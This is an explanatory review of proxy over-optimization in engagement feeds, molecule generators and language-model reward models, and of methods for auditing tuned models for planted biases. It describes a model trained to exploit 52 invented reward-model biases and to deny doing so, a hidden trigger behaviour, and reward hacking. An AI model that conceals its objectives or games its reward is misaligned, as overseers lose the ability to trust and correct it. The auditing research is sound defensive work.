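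This trade-off may come from the crude rating scale. People could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", and they said yes to about 64% of tweets. The two feeds shared 2.35 tweets on average, so a typical pool held 17 or 18 different tweets. About 11 of these had a yes, but the feed had only ten places, so the tie-breaking rule affects which tweets appear. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostility fell to 0.25 SD below the newest-first level. People wanted the tweets just as much, and the feed did not show them more from their own side than the original feeds did.

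### How far the ranking explains the difference

The two feeds drew on existing tweets for the same person at the same moment, and differed only in the rule that filled them. The person's politics, interests and choice of accounts to follow therefore cannot by themselves explain why one feed was angrier. Two tuned models, by contrast, can also differ because of chance in their training runs.

But besides ranking by engagement, that rule could add tweets from accounts the reader did not follow, so the two feeds drew on different pools of tweets. In the newest-first feeds, 69% of tweets came from accounts the reader followed, compared with 57% in the engagement feeds. The algorithm may also have favoured particular accounts. Musk's tweets appeared 151 times in the newest-first feeds and 1,387 times in the engagement feeds, which is about 8% of everything the algorithm showed. No other account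 gained more than 144 appearances. During the study, the news site Platformer alleged that Twitter had added code to boost Musk's tweets, which he denied.

Musk's tweets could account for part of the rise in hostility, but probably not all of it. His extra appearances took up about 7% of the engagement feeds. To add 3.1 points by themselves, roughly half of those tweets would have had to be hostile to the other side, which seems high. The data are public, so other researchers could check by repeating the analysis without his account.

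In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) used the same data to study which accounts gained visibility. They matched the 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from the algorithm than left-leaning accounts, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for verification status, agitating content and attention from Musk. Accounts that Musk replied to or retweeted gained more visibility, as did accounts that posted more agitating content. These are correlations, but they suggest that an apparent political bias can come from a reward for something else.

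In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm measured engagement by combining predictions of ten kinds of behaviour, which may favour different posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. They looked only at posts from accounts that each person followed, which removes the difference between pools of posts. They compared the values expressed in the posts, such as tradition or caring for others, with the person's own stated values. The values in the available posts correlated positively with people's own (0.30 on average), but the values that the algorithm amplified had a slight negative correlation with them (−0.15).

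Replies may be the reason. People mostly liked and reposted what matched their values, but the correlation between replying to a post and sharing its values was close to zero, and slightly negative for Democrats. Epstein and colleagues note that X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people often reply to argue, an algorithm with these weights will show them more posts they want to argue with. The evidence on replies is thin, since the team recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people, and fewer than 7% were replies. They say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

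### Newest-first is also a rule

A newest-first feed looks neutral because nobody trained it to maximize anything. But it favours whoever posts most often. Reuters appeared 532 times in the newest-first feeds and 14 times in the engagement feeds. For a shared pool of posts, the measured difference is therefore

Δ = (engagement feed − pool) − (newest-first feed − pool)

If news headlines are calmer than other tweets, the newest-first feed is calmer than the pool, and part of the 0.47 SD increase in anger comes from this calmer baseline. Researchers could estimate that part by adding a feed that picks followed accounts at random and shows one recent post from each. Weighting accounts equally is also a choice, but it would not favor accounts that post often.

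The algorithm also influences the baseline. Users who learn that angry tweets spread may write more of them, and these tweets appear in both feeds. People also follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them. Both effects make the two feeds more alike, so the comparison can miss part of engagement ranking's effect on the platform.

A later experiment detected the second effect. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or newest-first feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. People who switched from the newest-first feed to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists. In newest-first feeds collected from a small subset of participants who installed a browser extension, the share of posts from conservative accounts was then 9 percentage points higher for people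 who had made this switch than for people who had never switched.

Switching the algorithm on also moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. Switching it off had no comparable effect on people who had already been using it. Someone who tested only switching it off might have concluded that the algorithm did not influence opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think people kept their views partly because they kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm. But participants had chosen their original feeds, so unmeasured differences between the two groups could also contribute.

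### Researchers who write the ranking

Outside researchers do not control X's algorithm, and the company can change it without telling them, so some have built their own rankings. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment with an engagement ranking that imitates those of major platforms, a newest-first feed, and a ranking that limits the influence of extreme users. The team analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The third ranking reduced exposure to toxic posts, as the team designed it to do. The more informative result is that people enjoyed the platform just as much, which suggests that they did not miss those posts.

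Another approach keeps X's algorithm and changes one attribute of its output. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment that used a browser extension to move posts with partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's feeds. This changed how people felt about the opposing party. Both versions started with the posts X selected, so neither a boost for Musk nor a different pool of posts can explain the result. The experiment shows how such posts affect readers, but not whether maximizing engagement makes them common. According to Milli and colleagues, moving the hostile posts down did not reduce how often people liked and shared posts, so the platform would have lost little engagement by those two measures.

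## Molecule generators scored by a second, unoptimized predictor

Milli and colleagues could ask Twitter users whether they wanted the tweets that engagement ranking selected. Finding out whether a computer-designed molecule works takes longer, because somebody has to make it and test it in a laboratory. Until then, a chemist has only a predicted score, which the generator has already maximized.

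Chemists call this approach goal-directed generation. Researchers train a predictor on molecules that laboratories have tested against a target, usually a protein involved in a disease, so that it can estimate whether a new molecule would be active against that target. A generator produces molecules, the predictor scores them, and the generator is updated to produce higher-scoring ones. After many rounds, a chemist picks some of the top-scoring molecules to make. The predictor plays the same role as a reward model in RLHF, so if it overrates a chemical feature, most of the top-scoring molecules will have that feature.

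Wen and colleagues could detect these errors because they had the correct answers. For cases where the correct answers are unknown, *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019) proposed scoring the same molecules with other predictors that the generator never uses.

### One optimized predictor and two controls

Renz and colleagues chose three targets: JAK2 and EGFR, two proteins that some cancer drugs block, and DRD2, a dopamine receptor that antipsychotic drugs act on. For each target they split the tested molecules into two halves with the same share of active ones, then trained three predictors:

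| Predictor | Training data | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized predictor | Half 1 | Guides the generator |
| Model control | Half 1, with a different training seed | Only scores the results |
| Data control | Half 2 | Only scores the results |

All three were random forests, which are collections of decision trees. Each tree classifies a molecule as active or inactive based on the molecule's chemical fragments, and the score is the share of trees that classify it as active. A practitioner would normally treat the three forests as interchangeable.

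The team tested three generators. A genetic algorithm mutates and recombines molecules and keeps the best. A neural network called an LSTM writes molecules as strings of characters and then trains on its own highest-scoring ones. A particle swarm searches a numerical map of molecules that another neural network learned. Each generator ran ten times per target.

*An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the study, reports the same pattern for every target and generator. The optimized score rose above both control scores and ended further from the data control score than from the model control score. The data control score sometimes stalled or fell while the optimized score was still rising.

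The two controls separate two kinds of error. For any molecule,

optimized − data control = (optimized − model control) + (model control − data control)

Suppose a generated molecule scores 0.9 with the optimized predictor, 0.7 with the model control and 0.4 with the data control. The optimized predictor and the model control were both trained on half 1, so the difference of 0.2 between their scores comes from the random choices made in building each forest. Renz and colleagues call this exploiting a model-specific bias. The remaining difference of 0.3 between the two controls comes from the data. Perhaps most active molecules in half 1 happen to belong to one chemical family, so forests trained on it overrate that family, while a forest trained on half 2 would not.

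Consistent with this, the generated molecules resembled those in half 1 more than those in half 2. Renz and colleagues suggested stopping the generator when the control scores stop rising. But if the control scores are used to choose when to stop, they also affect which molecules the chemist sees, so they no longer provide an independent check on those molecules.

### Disagreement before optimization

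Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, objected that the predictors might disagree just as much about real molecules. Two predictors can be equally accurate overall and still rank different molecules at the top. That was likely here because the datasets were small: 842 molecules for EGFR (40 active), 667 for JAK2 (140 active) and 842 for DRD2 (59 active). A predictor trained on half of the EGFR data has only 20 active molecules to learn from.

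The covariance rule from the analysis of sycophancy shows why ordinary disagreement would produce a growing gap. Let the reward be the optimized score S, and let the attribute be the gap between S and the data control score D. For gentle optimization,

Δ(S − D) ≈ β × Cov(S − D, S) = β × [Var(S) − Cov(S, D)]

If the two scores have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, the gap between them grows by β × Var(S) × (1 − ρ), while the data control score rises by β × Var(S) × ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, the data control score rises half as fast as the optimized score, and the gap keeps widening. This happens even if the generator only makes molecules that already score well more common.

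Langevin and colleagues set aside 10% of each dataset to measure the disagreement on real molecules, then trained the three forests on the rest. The held-out set for EGFR had only about 84 molecules, so they enlarged it tenfold with close chemical relatives, made by swapping the groups attached to a common ring structure. This smooths the estimates but adds less information than new, unrelated molecules would.

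The predictors did disagree, with the average difference between the optimized and data control scores reaching about 0.3 for all three targets among the molecules with the highest optimized scores. In the EGFR data, the best molecules scored between 0.5 and 0.6 with the optimized predictor and below 0.2 with the data control. For EGFR and DRD2, the highest-scoring molecules were much more similar to half 1 than to half 2, although no generator had produced them. A generator that only found more molecules like these would show both symptoms that Renz and colleagues reported.

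### Testing for more than reweighting

Langevin and colleagues then checked whether the generators produced a larger gap than expected from this disagreement. They divided the range of optimized scores into 25 bins and, for each generated molecule, drew ten control scores from real molecules in the same bin. They compared the generated molecules' average control scores with the interval that contained 95% of these draws. The averages never fell below the interval for either control.

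This is a sensible test because an ideal tuned generator reweights molecules only by their optimized score. Molecules with the same optimized score therefore keep their relative proportions, and the distribution of their control scores doesn't change. A control score lower than the bins predict would be evidence that the generator had done more than reweight, and was producing molecules that the optimized predictor scores too high by a larger margin than it does real ones.

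But the test is lenient, because the interval describes individual molecules, while the curves compared with it are averages over many molecules, which vary much less. Suppose real molecules in a bin have control scores from 0.05 to 0.45, with a mean of 0.20. A large batch of generated molecules averaging 0.08 would pass, although reweighting predicts an average close to 0.20. The comparison also needs real molecules that score as high as the generated ones, and for EGFR no real molecules scored above about 0.6.

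In one passage, Langevin and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the initial disagreement explains the whole gap, which is a fair reading of the test. Elsewhere they say that it does explain the gap, which is a stronger claim than the test supports.

They also ran the generators on two tasks where the predictors agreed from the start. For JAK2, they kept the same molecules but built smoother forests, with 200 trees instead of 100 and at least three training molecules at the end of each branch instead of one. For a new target, the enzyme ALDH1, they grouped 128 molecules into 64 pairs of very similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves. In both tasks, the control scores stayed close to the optimized score throughout the optimization.

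The JAK2 result is good evidence that unstable predictors cause much of the gap, since changing only the forests made the predictors agree. The ALDH1 result is weaker evidence, because when the two halves contain very similar molecules, a chance pattern in half 1 is probably also in half 2, and the data control can't detect it. Agreement between the predictors would then be little evidence that either is right.

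In both tasks, the generators also started from different molecules than in the original study. Renz and colleagues had used a random sample from ChEMBL, a large public database of molecules and their biological effects, while Langevin and colleagues used the molecules they had set aside. Langevin and colleagues argue that a generator should start from the kind of molecules the predictor was trained on, and say that their good result depends on this. A generator that starts further from the training data might still find molecules that a predictor scores too highly, even if the predictor is reliable on its own data.

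### What remains of the original claim

In practice, a chemist who sees a molecule with an optimized score of 0.9 should still expect a second predictor to score it lower, whatever the reason. The objective does cause the bias in one sense. Langevin and colleagues agree that if several equally good predictors score different molecules highly, choosing one of them biases the generator toward the molecules that predictor scores highly.

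Renz and colleagues' explanation is less secure because they did not measure how much the predictors disagreed beforehand. The strongest remaining evidence for it is that the data control score sometimes fell, whereas gentle reweighting should raise both scores if they correlate positively. Reweighting could still lower the control score if the highest-scoring molecules have lower control scores than middling ones, but the fall could also mean that the generator had begun producing unfamiliar molecules. Comparing the average control score with the average that the bins predict, instead of with an interval for individual molecules, would help to distinguish these two causes.

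Many of the high-scoring molecules in the original study also contained reactive groups, nitrogen–fluorine bonds or long chains that chemists could not realistically make. Even in the tasks where the predictors agreed, the LSTM generated molecules with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds, and all three predictors scored them highly. Langevin and colleagues conclude that implausible structures and disagreement between predictors are largely independent problems. A small gap between the predictors' scores therefore does not show an auditor that the molecules are plausible, since predictors built from the same kind of data and features can share the same error.

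### Greasy molecules and shared errors

Some shared errors come from the scoring method itself. Docking software simulates how a molecule fits into a protein's pocket and estimates how tightly it binds, with lower scores meaning a better fit. In *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models*, Guo and Schwaller (2024) used a generator called Saturn to optimize only the docking score against ClpP, a protein-cutting enzyme. The best-scoring molecules were heavy and greasy, with many carbon atoms. Such molecules tend to dissolve badly and stick to many proteins besides the target, so they make poor drugs.

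The demonstration was a single run, which the researchers intended only as an illustration. But they note that other generators optimized for the same score also produced molecules with low drug-likeness, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely a molecule's basic properties match those of known drugs. Here are two of those generators beside Saturn's results with broader objectives:

| Objective | Generator | Molecular weight | Drug-likeness | Synthesis route found |
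|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docking | GraphGA | 521 | 0.32 | 0% |
| Docking | RGFN | 526 | 0.23 | 65% |
| Docking and synthesis route | Saturn | 442 | 0.36 | 84% |
| Docking, synthesis route, drug-likeness and simplicity | Saturn | 368 | 0.70 | 91% |

A synthesis route counts as found if the program AiZynthFinder finds a way to make the molecule from commercially available ingredients. The two docking-only generators had 400 times as many scoring attempts as Saturn, and RGFN builds molecules from known reactions, so differences between the generators explain part of the contrast.

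The two Saturn rows are a much better comparison because they use the same generator, pretraining data and number of scoring attempts, with ten training seeds for each objective. Adding drug-likeness and simplicity to the objective nearly doubled drug-likeness and lowered the average weight by about 75 units. Weight was not a separate goal, but the drug-likeness measure takes it into account. Saturn found about 49 distinct molecules per run with docking scores below −10 under the narrower objective, but only about four under the broader one. The table covers only molecules that passed this threshold, so its last row is based on far fewer molecules.

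Drug-likeness exposed the greasy molecules because it measures something other than docking score. A second docking program that also gave them high scores would probably not have exposed them. But once Saturn optimizes drug-likeness too, a high value is no longer independent evidence that a molecule is a good candidate. The same is true of synthesis routes, and Guo and Schwaller stress that a route found by software does not guarantee that chemists can make the molecule.

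### A more expensive scorer

*Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* (2026) still lists exploitation of the reward as a risk for generators trained by reinforcement learning. In *Training Large Language Models for Small-Molecule Design with Synthetic Task Scaling*, Hu, Chennakesavalu and colleagues (2026) trained eleven versions of a 35-billion-parameter language model to improve a given molecule. One version learned only from tasks with simple chemical properties, such as weight. The other ten started with those tasks and then trained mostly or entirely on docking scores, which take seconds to compute. The team tested all eleven with a different kind of score, based on quantum mechanics, which agrees fairly well with measured binding but was too slow to use in training because it takes tens of minutes per molecule.

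All ten versions trained on simple properties and then on docking scored better on the second predictor than the version trained on simple properties alone, by 0.75 to 3.88 kcal/mol. Most of these gains were two to three standard errors above zero. Another version, trained on docking from the start, learned to answer in a single turn without really optimizing the molecule. After practice on simpler tasks, optimizing the docking score seems to have taught the model something that carried over to the second predictor, which is the opposite of what happened with the greasy molecules. A likely reason is that the docking tasks also limited weight and other properties. The ten successful versions tended to make molecules smaller, whereas the model they started from tended to make them larger.

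The compute-intensive score was an imperfect control because the model could call it up to five times per attempt during the test and use the results to revise its design. The ten versions may partly have learned to use feedback better, and they did call the score more often than the version trained on simple properties alone. A stricter test would withhold the compute-intensive score until the model had submitted its final molecule, then compare it with the docking score for the same molecule. The same software also places the molecule in the pocket before either score is computed, so a wrong placement can make both scores wrong.

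### Control scores for language models

The design can be applied to text almost unchanged. Researchers could split a set of human preference comparisons in two, train two reward models on one half with different seeds and a third on the other half, and tune a language model against only one of the three. Splitting by rater rather than by comparison would be better, so that one group's tastes do not influence all three reward models.

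Raw reward scores are harder to compare than the scores of random forests, because each reward model can add its own constant to the scores for a given prompt. Researchers could instead count how often each reward model scores the tuned model's answer above the base model's. If the optimized reward model scores the tuned answer higher on 90% of prompts and the control reward model does so on 65%, the gap is 25 percentage points.

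The researchers would also need the check that Renz and colleagues left out. Before tuning, they could take pairs of answers from the base model, group them by the margin between the optimized reward model's two scores, and record how often the control ranks the pair in the same order. Suppose the rankings match on 80% of pairs with a given margin. If they match on only 60% of tuned-versus-base pairs with the same margin, tuning has probably produced answers that exploit the optimized reward model in particular. This check is easier for text than for molecules, because a language model can generate as many answers as the researchers can score.

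*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can agree with the true reward on nearly everything the base model writes and still overrate a few rare outputs, which tuning then makes common. Even a large sample of the base model's answers can miss these outputs. In one experiment, a language model answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, and 3.1% of its answers were wrong. By the paper's calculation, ideal tuning at β = 4 toward a judge that rewarded agreement with the user would raise the error rate to 37.7%. Correcting the judge on 256 answers drawn from the base model left the rate above 33%, because nearly all of those answers were right and did not reveal the problem.

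The proposed alternative draws the answers from a distribution called the envelope, which gives extra weight to outputs that could become common after tuning. With 256 of these answers, the error rate fell to 2.1%.

They found a similar effect when they actually tuned a model to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded complete notes, and so overrated those with invented measurements such as blood pressure. The researchers revised the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes. Only 1.6% of the base model's notes contained three or more invented measurements, so eight random notes from it have only a 12% chance of including one. When the eight notes came from the base model, 19.8% of the tuned model's notes had three or more invented measurements, compared with 1.0% when they came from the envelope. These are averages over three training seeds, and another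 language model, not a physician, checked the notes.

This is consistent with Langevin and colleagues' argument. Ideal tuning would still leave the control scores unchanged among answers with the same optimized score, but a sample from the base model may contain no answers with the scores tuning reaches. An auditor who measures disagreement beforehand should therefore also score answers from a model already tuned against the reward, and check whether the disagreement is concentrated in kinds of answers the base model rarely produces.

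## Finding planted biases from differences between a base and a tuned model

In most of the comparisons so far, researchers knew which attribute they wanted to measure, such as agreement with the user, invented figures or hostile tweets. Someone auditing a finished language model may not know which biases to look for, and by guessing will miss any they don't think of. Several methods try to identify these biases by finding where a tuned model's calculations differ most from its base's. To test such a method, researchers plant biases in a model so that they know what the method should find.

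In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model for an auditing game to act on 52 invented beliefs about what reward models score highly, and to conceal that it was doing so. One belief is that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish. Another is that they give higher scores to numbers with a decimal place, so the model writes that August has 31.0 days. A more dangerous one is that they give lower scores to health advice that tells the user to see a doctor.

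Four teams of people then investigated the model. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) note in *Diff Mining* that not all of the teams succeeded, even after tens of hours of work. Their own method produced words related to about a third of the beliefs in a single automatic pass over a public copy of the model.

### Planting the beliefs

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, made the copy from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which its developers had already trained as an assistant. They planted the beliefs in three stages:

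1. The model learned to predict synthetic documents that described the 52 preferences as research findings.
2. It wrote six answers to each of many everyday prompts. For four of the six, hidden instructions told it to maximize its reward score, and the researchers began its answer with a plan to exploit the biases. A classifier counted how many biases each answer applied, and DPO then trained the model to favour the two highest-scoring answers over the two lowest.
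3. Claude tried many ways of making the model confess, and a further round of DPO taught it to conceal its objective.

The second stage left out five of the beliefs, so the model had seen them only in the documents. After that stage it acted on those five more often too, so it had learned something more general than the specific behaviors trained in that stage. But the wider goal of pleasing reward models seems weaker in the copy than in the original. Both teams put a news article describing a new preference in the prompt. Training made the original 11 percentage points more likely to follow the preference when the article attributed it to reward models rather than to someone else. The copy showed only a small effect.

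The third stage worked well. Before it, when a user asked why the model had given a probability as odds of 1:28, the model said that reward models prefer this. Afterwards, it said that it found the format helpful. Confessions fell almost to zero, even when the questioner knew the secret. *Did you lie?* (2026) also reports that Llama 3.3 70B describes itself unreliably, both in its original form and after this training, so an auditor can't determine its biases by asking it.

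### Counting the tokens that tuning raised

Diff Mining doesn't ask either model to write anything. Both read the same ordinary web text, and at each position each model gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, the score that determines how likely that token is to come next. For a token v after a text x, the first step is to subtract:

d(v, x) = logit_tuned(v | x) − logit_base(v | x)

The second step keeps the K tokens whose logits tuning raised most at that position:

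S(x) = the K tokens with the largest d(v, x)

The third step counts how often each token makes it into these sets:

count(v) = number of positions x where v is in S(x)

An auditor reads the K tokens with the highest counts, in order. Kocher and colleagues suggest using the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 texts, with K = 100. In a small test model, the method also worked with a few hundred texts or about ten positions per text. It needs the logits of both models and a shared vocabulary. Log-probabilities would also work, because at any one position the differences in log-probability between the models rank the tokens in the same order as the differences in logits. The implicit reward from the analysis of sycophancy also ranks them in this order.

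Logits can reveal changes far too small to notice in the output. In a model trained on false facts about cake baking, the logit of "cake" was higher than in the base model at 29,862 of 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average. This increase makes "cake" about 19 times more likely (e^2.94) relative to a token whose logit stayed the same. If the base model gave "cake" a one in ten million chance in the middle of a football report, the tuned model would give it only about one in 500,000.

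On the 70B copy, the researchers matched tokens in the list to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. These are some of the tokens, with the share of positions at which each was among the 100 most raised:

| Token | Share of positions | Planted belief about what reward models favour |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.6% | (all the beliefs concern AI reward models) |
| Kotlin | 14.9% | Kotlin code without nullable types |
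| chocolate | 12.5% | Recipes with chocolate |
| atomic | 11.5% | An element's atomic number in brackets |
| decimal | 10.8% | Numbers with a decimal place |
| JavaScript | 7.8% | JavaScript without semicolons |
| Hindi | 7.7% | Hindi without English loanwords |
| for | 7.7% | None |

If the raised tokens were random picks from a vocabulary of 100,000, each would appear at 0.1% of positions, so all these rates are far above chance. But the rate for "for" is among them, and the list also contains "in", "to", "and" and several digits. Below the first few places, the planted subjects and filler have similar counts, so the auditor has to read the list to pick out the meaningful tokens.

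The choice of text also affects which biases show up. One belief is that reward models prefer Spanish answers that contain a colour word. No colours appear in the top 50 tokens on English web text, but on multilingual text "color" ranks first, with "verde" and "violet" further down. On a set of school mathematics problems, "odds" rises to fourth place, which matches a belief about writing probabilities as odds. An auditor who tries several kinds of text can find more biases and learn something about when each one applies.

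The researchers could see the 52 beliefs when they made their matches, which is much easier than discovering the beliefs. "Tech" fits a belief that answers about technology should urge users to keep up with its progress, but few auditors would infer that belief from the word. Nobody tested whether an auditor could work out the beliefs from the list, so the one-third figure is not comparable with the human teams' results.

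### Separating several topics

A single ranked list mixes all the planted subjects together. To pull them apart, Kocher and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorization, which looks for groups of tokens that rise in the same places. They build a table M with one row per position and one column per token. Each row keeps the K largest positive differences and has zeros elsewhere. They then look for two much smaller tables whose product comes close to M:

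M ≈ W × H

Each of the B rows of H gives the weight of every token in one topic, and W gives the weight of each topic at every position. Neither table can have negative entries, so topics can only add to each other. If "cake" and "culinary" tend to rise together after one kind of text, and "script" and "code" after another, the closest match with two topics will put the first pair in one row of H and the second pair in the other.

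They tried this with five topics on a model trained on false facts about cake baking and comments in Python code. The first topic contained baking words in English and Chinese. The second contained programming words and a stray "Cake". The third was almost entirely fragments of capitalized words from the headings of the synthetic training documents. Of the last two, one contained word endings and the other a mix that shared only spacing and capitalization. The method separated the two subjects, but most of its topics reflect how the training documents looked. The auditor also has to choose the number of topics without knowing how many biases there are. The paper does not report a factorization for the model with 52 beliefs, where that choice would be much harder.

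### What a token leaves open

The token "chocolate" indicates a subject, but an auditor can't tell from it whether the tuned model adds chocolate to recipes, leaves it out, or just knows a lot about it. Tokens such as "Kotlin" and "Hindi" are even less informative because they indicate only the context in which the planted habit appears, whereas "atomic" and "decimal" at least hint at the habit itself.

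An auditor who knows where to look needs few samples to establish the direction. They can ask both models for recipes and compare how often chocolate appears. If the tuned model used it in 40% of recipes and the base model in 5%, the sample-size formula for comparing two frequencies gives about 19 recipes per model, or about 44 if the auditor tests 100 tokens with a Bonferroni correction. Without the token, the auditor would have had to think of asking for recipes and then of checking them for chocolate.

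It is less clear that the list reflects the model's behaviour, because much of it may come from the documents in the first stage. "AI" heads the list, although the last stage trained the model not to talk about reward models. About a dozen of the beliefs concern things to avoid, such as semicolons in JavaScript. Training a model to leave those out should not make it more likely to predict the word "JavaScript" in ordinary web text, but training it on many documents about JavaScript would. Even the colour words fit this explanation, since the second stage left out five beliefs, including the one about Spanish.

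Running Diff Mining on each training stage separately would help to settle this. The first comparison would be between the original Llama and the model trained on the documents, and the second between that model and the one after the second stage. If "chocolate" appeared only in the first comparison, the method would have found what the model had read rather than what its reward favoured.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests two methods on 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour. One method isolates the dominant direction in which tuning changed the model's weights. It did much better than earlier methods on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but barely better than the baseline on models that had learned from transcripts. Whether a method finds a planted bias can therefore depend on how researchers planted it.

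### Reading internal activity

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, had earlier compared the models' internal activity instead of their logits. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), runs both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. At each position j it records h(j), the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at its middle layer, and averages the difference:

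δ(j) = mean over texts of [h_tuned(j) − h_base(j)]

ADL then interprets δ in three ways. The logit lens applies the model's output layer directly to δ, skipping the later layers, to produce a ranking of tokens. Patchscope inserts δ into a prompt made of repeated tokens and records which token the model predicts next. Steering adds a multiple of δ to the tuned model's activations as it generates text. When the researchers steered the cake-baking model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced what looked like the start of a baking manual.

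They tested ADL on 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, trained on subjects such as false facts, bad medical advice or a secret word. A GPT-5 agent read the ADL results, asked the models up to five questions and described what they had been trained on. It identified the broad subject for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had no ADL results but could ask 50 questions. Details were harder to identify. The agent with ADL scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, and the agent without it did so for 1%.

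This test is harder than matching tokens to a known list because the agent had to commit to a description. But most of these models had one subject rather than 52.

### Exaggerating the difference

A third method produces whole sentences. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) adds a multiple of the logit difference to the tuned model's logits and samples each next token from the result:

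logit_amplified = logit_tuned + α × (logit_tuned − logit_base)

The formula for the ideal tuned model shows what this does. If an answer consists of a single token, then

amplified(v) ∝ base(v) × exp((1 + α) × β × reward(v))

so amplification has the same effect as raising the optimization strength from β to (1 + α)β. In the worked example on sycophancy, the tuned model agreed with a mistaken user 41.4% of the time at β = 1. With α = 1, the amplified model would agree 53.8% of the time. For longer answers the correspondence is only approximate, because each token has its own scaling.

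Amplification makes rare behaviour much easier to find. Goodfire studied a model that repeats a hateful phrase when a trigger word appears in the prompt. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in about 1 in 5,000 ordinary answers, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50. The auditor sees the behaviour itself rather than a list of tokens, so the direction of the bias is usually obvious.

But an amplified model can behave differently from the tuned model. Goodfire warns that amplification overestimates how common a behaviour is, and it can also get the sign of a bias wrong. In the earlier construction where a few corrections scored very highly, the model tuned at β = 0.5 agreed more often than its base. Amplifying it with α = 3 would give the model for β = 2, which almost never agrees. A large α also makes the text incoherent, and Kocher and colleagues point out that this may happen before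 a faint bias appears. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it never samples from the altered logits.

### Mixing other text into the tuning data

Developers rarely tune a model on one subject alone. To test how much ADL depends on single-subject training, Minder and colleagues mixed up to 80,000 ordinary web texts into a training set of 40,000 synthetic documents. Adding just 4,000 web texts substantially reduced the traces. With 40,000 of each, the agent's average score no longer exceeded 2 out of 5 for any of the three models they tried. For the smallest Llama, 4,000 web texts were enough to remove the readable traces, but the model also learned the false facts less well, so the bias itself was weaker.

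Kocher and colleagues repeated this test on a cake-baking version of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL at every ratio of web texts to synthetic documents, up to two to one, and an agent that read its tokens gave better descriptions. The result is encouraging, but the test covers only one subject and one small model. It also uses the logit-lens version of ADL, although Minder and colleagues had found Patchscope more informative.

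Diff Mining probably has the advantage because it looks at each position separately, while ADL averages over all texts. Suppose dilution leaves "oven" raised by 3 at one position in ten and unchanged elsewhere. Its average rise is 0.3, less than that of a filler token raised by 0.5 everywhere. But "oven" could still be among the most raised tokens at 10% of positions, while the filler token might never be. Consistent with this, Kocher and colleagues got mostly noise when they ranked tokens by average logit difference.

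In many cases, dilution with web text also made pornographic and vulgar words more likely. Kocher and colleagues think that the web text contained such language, or that further training on it undid some of the suppression from the model's earlier tuning. An auditor who found these words in the list might well wrongly report them as a planted bias.

Goodfire tested dilution by mixing bad medical advice with good medical advice instead of unrelated text. When 5% of the advice was bad, a tuned Llama with 1 billion parameters gave a harmful answer to a question about an unhappy marriage about once in 10,000 attempts. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate to once in 30. Amplification helped most when the bad advice was scarce. This shows that it can find a behaviour that most of the training data contradict, but not how well it works when the data include a large volume of unrelated text.

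### Why narrow tuning is easy to read

Minder and colleagues suspected that these traces were a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can predict the documents slightly better by making cake-related text more likely whatever the input. Training doesn't penalize this bias because the training data contains no other kind of text.

They tested this by removing the lean. While the tuned model read a text, they replaced only its activity along the direction δ with the base model's activity. In all three models, this made predictions of the training documents worse. For Qwen and Llama, it made predictions of ordinary text better, as one would expect if the lean helped only with the training documents. For Gemma, predictions of ordinary text became slightly worse, but replacing other directions also made them worse, so that result is hard to interpret. Together with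 the effect of dilution, this is good evidence that the traces are readable because the training data is narrow.

The researchers also compared the narrowly tuned models with raw pretrained ones, so the difference included all the tuning that had made the pretrained model an assistant. The agent still recognized the false facts roughly as well as before. Tuning on one narrow subject had affected δ more than all the earlier tuning. The researchers found little or no trace of ordinary chat tuning when they examined it alone, and a partial trace of tuning for a broader specialist field.

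This matters for biases like sycophancy, which come from broad tuning. The second stage of the 52-belief model isn't much like broad tuning either, because its reward counted the planted biases directly, whereas a reward model that favours flattery does so as a by-product of scoring everything else. The 52 beliefs are more varied than a single fact about cake, and the concealment training makes them harder to find than most, but documents had spelled out every one of them.

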